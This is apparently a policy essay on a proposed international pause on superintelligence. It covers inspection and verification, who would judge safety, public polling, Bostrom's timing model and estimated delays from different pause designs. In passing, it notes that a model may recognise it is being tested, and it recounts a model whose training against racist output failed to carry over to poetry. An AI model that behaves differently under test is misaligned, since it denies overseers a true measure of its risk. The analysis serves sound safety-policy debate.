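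The government could also let inspectors practise in Britain, as it did at military sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips. Foreign inspectors could try to work out what it was doing while AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre tried to deceive them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) called for exercises in which experts look for ways round the checks before a hostile government does. The register of computing suppliers in the ASI Bill would give officials more practice.

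Britain also has academic expertise in verification. Researchers at Oxford led one of the largest studies of the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere. China could test a published method for itself even if it distrusted British inspectors.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Britain would have little say in how inspectors used these methods, because it would have no seat on the council at first. An earlier version, *Article III* on the If Anyone Builds It website, would have set up an International Superintelligence Agency. All its members would have belonged to a conference that set policy and elected the council. Britain has good reason to prefer the earlier version, although a large conference might be slow to respond when a new training method made the limits obsolete.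 Under the later draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. Negotiators could combine that power with the earlier version's wider membership.

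## Deciding how long a pause should last

Lord Hunt's article gives no date for ending the moratorium. As Hardin sets out, the coalition Lord Hunt cites would lift its ban once there was "broad" agreement among scientists that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The organisers did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met, or how much agreement or support would be enough.

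### Who would judge the science

The obvious candidates to judge whether there is a consensus are the UN's scientific panel on AI, the experts who write the International AI Safety Report, and the network of government testing bodies that Britain coordinates. Any of them would need a voting rule. If the rule required unanimity, a few researchers who oppose superintelligence on principle could keep the ban in place forever, while a simple majority of people in the field might let employees of AI companies decide the result. A four-fifths vote by scientists with no financial stake would be a fair reading of "broad" consensus.

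The judges would also need a precise question. In AI Impacts' surveys, at least half the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or less, so a majority might already agree that superintelligence will probably be safe. That standard is too low, since nobody would open a bridge that was only probably safe. Governments would have to name an acceptable level of risk, such as one in a thousand, and ask the judges whether the evidence shows that the risk is below it.

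A developer might offer a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system will not cause serious harm. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. A moratorium would remove part of this problem, because an unconvincing argument would leave the halt in place, but auditors would still face the same pressure.

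Tests are more objective, but establishing a low risk takes many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk eight times in ten, so a few tests would barely distinguish them. If the tests were independent, assessors would need about 300 passes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 per cent (0.99^300 is about 0.05). A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and the tests would have to work even then.

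### How far away a consensus is

That leaves a theory of why control would hold. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, co-founded a research organisation called Resolution to look for one. In June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the leading companies all plan to train their models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he knows of no "strong argument" that it will.

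Irving's main worry is that all the evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects. He expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, and nobody can predict how they will behave after that. He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where researchers trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they later trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed polite but it readily wrote racist verse. Irving recalled arguing about this with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't want anyone to rely on it.

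He uses Lyndon Johnson to illustrate what a theory might cover. As US Senate majority leader, Johnson would watch members come and go and call a vote when his side briefly outnumbered the other. An equally skilled opponent could have exposed the trick and had the rule changed. Developers might train AI systems to expose one another's tricks in the same way, and a mathematical argument that honesty wins such contests would be real progress towards a consensus. A proof that honesty can lose would also be useful, because it would rule out a method before anyone relied on it.

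Some researchers think the condition can never be met. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully predict or control an agent more intelligent than themselves. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from computability theory, since no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. But that result doesn't rule out a sound argument that a particular program is safe, which is all its engineers need. Yampolskiy's claim is harder to answer, and if he is right, the Statement's conditional ban would be permanent.

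Those who think a solution exists disagree about how long it will take. Amodei has argued that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. Scher and colleagues allow for "potentially decades". A minister proposing a moratorium on the Statement's terms could not honestly tell Parliament which of these timescales to expect.

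### What the public would accept

Public buy-in is easier to measure, though governments would first have to decide whose opinion counts. Nobody can freely poll Chinese citizens on their government's AI policy, and a worldwide referendum is not going to happen. In Britain, a vote in Parliament would be the natural test.

Alongside the Statement, its organisers published a Future of Life Institute survey of about 2,000 American adults, conducted in late September and early October 2025. Some 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, as *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* also reports. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who would never accept it, and only the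 first group could supply the public buy-in.

Public support varies greatly with the wording of the question. In a YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, while 60 per cent supported a ban on developing AI "smarter" than humans. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between safety rules and speed, and 80 per cent preferred to keep rules even if AI developed more slowly. In an American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in April 2023, about 70 per cent wanted regulation of AI, while 51 per cent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent opposed it.

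Campaigners sponsored two of these polls, and people who have never thought about superintelligence will still answer a question about it. None of the questions mentioned the possible downsides of a halt. When pollsters asked Britons in 2025 to name the country's most important problems, immigration, the economy and the health service dominated the answers, and AI barely featured. The incidents of 2026 may have changed that. If they haven't, a government could probably introduce a moratorium without losing votes and later drop it without losing many.

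The public might also oppose lifting a ban even after scientists had agreed it was safe to do so. A perfectly controllable superintelligence could still do most people's jobs, and people who expected to lose their income would have good reason to vote against allowing it. Strong public buy-in might therefore depend on promises about pay and ownership, which safety researchers can't make.

### The cost of waiting

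In the January debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Lord Patel worried about losing new sources of energy and ways to manage climate change, as well as medical discoveries. Baroness Lloyd called AI "a driver of national renewal" and listed the government's existing commitments, including more than £500 million for British start-ups and five zones for new data centres.

Irving answers that the world has barely begun to use the models it has. He told Reed that if all training stopped, people would keep finding better uses for existing models for ten years or more, and growth would continue. He admits that stronger models would do more, and more cheaply, but he would still choose the extra time. His argument is a better answer to ministers, who mostly want growth, than to Lord Patel. Better use of existing models would not help a patient waiting for a treatment that only a stronger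 model could find.

Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, gave a different reason for refusing to pause. She said it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wants an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, not a British halt while other countries continue. That answers Kendall only if such an agreement is possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Catching up may take longer than that, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to copy and less to steal.

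Progress can also build up during a pause. If governments stopped large training runs but researchers kept improving their methods, the first run after the pause would be a much bigger step than usual. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer returning after five years could get 243 times as much from the same chips, before counting any new ones. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to adjust to the stages in between. Negotiators could reduce the danger by restricting research as well as training, though this would require intrusive controls. They could also raise the limits in small steps when the pause ended and require tests at each step.

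Other critics fear that AI development would never restart. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that heavy investment drives most current progress and that investors might not come back if they were scared away. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of a sudden jump, since a collapse in investment would leave fewer chips and researchers to produce one. Katja Grace (2026), who led the AI Impacts surveys, thinks a very long halt unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Her point about priorities is fair, though governments sometimes keep bans long after the original reason has gone.

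### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom makes the most careful attempt to weigh these drawbacks against safety. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a safe superintelligence could cure ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those figures, an immediate launch would raise the life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance of superintelligence killing everyone was above 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, that limit would fall to 33 per cent.

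The more useful version of his model allows for waiting. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, and let safety research cut that risk by a fixed proportion g every year, so that r = −ln(1 − g). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a safe launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. Each year of delay costs the lives of those who die before the launch, and it is worth paying only while the risk is falling fast enough. The formula gives these waits:

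| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom's main finding is that most of the waits are short. Some of the results are hard to accept as public policy. With a 50 per cent risk and almost no progress on safety, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to launch after eight months, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent.

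These results follow from counting only people alive now. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect the best date overall. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the answer is very different. In a 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises, waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety work adds no more to the chance of success than other dangers take away. If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, a 20 per cent risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about 29 years instead of eight months. The right length for a moratorium therefore depends at least as much on what people owe to future generations as on any fact about AI.

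Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because they can then study that system directly. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Irving's worry about a phase shift lends this some support, since experiments on weaker models may not reveal how a stronger one behaves. But Bostrom's approach assumes that developers can hold such a system safely while they study it. Westover compares waiting until the last moment to driving towards a cliff and trusting the brakes. Thieves might steal the model in the meantime, and governments would have little time left to negotiate. Researchers would learn less per month under Lord Hunt's early halt, but nobody would have to contain a superintelligence for them to study.

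### What six weeks buys

A pause is useful only if it delays the danger, and halting one activity may barely delay it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Krym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland modelled the delay for the AI Futures Project and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought this estimate was slightly too low.

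The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is a long time to give a competitor, but Anthropic's staff and their AI agents can keep running smaller experiments and finding better methods in the meantime. The training run will benefit from what they learn, which will make up for most of the lost time.

Measures that slow the research itself do much better:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
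| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model can do AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait before each new model can do AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for research into capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

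The first three estimates are Lifland's. The last comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also for the AI Futures Project. The waiting periods work better than a single delay because they apply to every new model, so each generation starts later. But researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that even a 60-day wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei said would help. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm the project's estimates. All these figures depend on that model's assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself.

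The moratorium Lord Hunt calls for could last for months and achieve very little if it covered only training. It would also have to cover AI research done by AI, the activity that most worries AISI.

The time would also have to be put to use. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes between the ability to hold back AI development, progress on safety, and the ability to measure risk. A moratorium supplies only the first. Irving told Reed that even a few months could help if companies moved staff and computing power to safety, and that they might then be able to use safer methods that run two to ten times more slowly. A treaty could require some of this, for example by making companies that stop training devote a share of their computing power to safety research.

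### Three ways to end a pause

Lawmakers could write a ban with no end date, a halt that expires unless they renew it, or a halt that ends when certain conditions are met. The choice matters most when the parties disagree, because the default written into the text then applies.

| | What ends it | If the United States and China disagree | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban | A new law or treaty | The halt continues | Nobody ever lifts it |
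| Fixed term with renewal | The term runs out | The halt ends | It lapses while the danger remains |
| Conditional pause | Judges find that the conditions are met | It depends on who appoints the judges | The judges give way, or the conditions are too vague to apply |

ControlAI's draft bill would impose an indefinite ban, though its emergency directions would last up to six months and be renewable. Bostrom fears that a strict worldwide prohibition is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work and show that it was safe. He prefers that a leading developer use its head start to take extra precautions, since that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But leads are a few months at most, so such a pause would be too short for anyone who expects the safety problem to take years to solve.

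A fixed term would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, and companies could plan around it. But either great power could end the halt by refusing to renew it, and both would have reason to prepare for the expiry date. A longer term would only postpone these problems. The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes, would delay superintelligence until 2040, and nobody can know now whether that will be too early or needlessly late. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position. He would rather adjust the speed of development as the risks change.

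Bostrom's work on testing implies that, when the risk is uncertain and tests can reveal more about it, a rule that ties the length of a pause to the results does better than any end date chosen in advance. An earlier moratorium suggests what such a rule needs. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later, at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with laboratory precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. They could agree quickly because they already knew how to contain microbes.

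The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. In the early 1990s its scientists agreed on a method for setting safe catches. The members never used it, because many governments and their voters opposed whaling regardless of the scientific advice, and the halt is still in force. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. Commercial whaling came close to meeting the Statement's scientific condition for lifting a ban, but it lacked the public buy-in the Statement also requires.

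To end a conditional pause at the right time, governments could name the judges in the treaty, state the level of risk they must rule on and require an annual public report. Lifting the pause should require a vote in favour, so that a deadlock would not restart development. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested something similar on a smaller scale, with limits that hold until researchers reach a "concrete milestone" in understanding AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that developers can game his proposed measure, but consider it harder to game than a safety case. Pachocki has not yet said what the milestone is. A moratorium would need one before it began, while nobody yet knew which company or country would benefit from meeting it.
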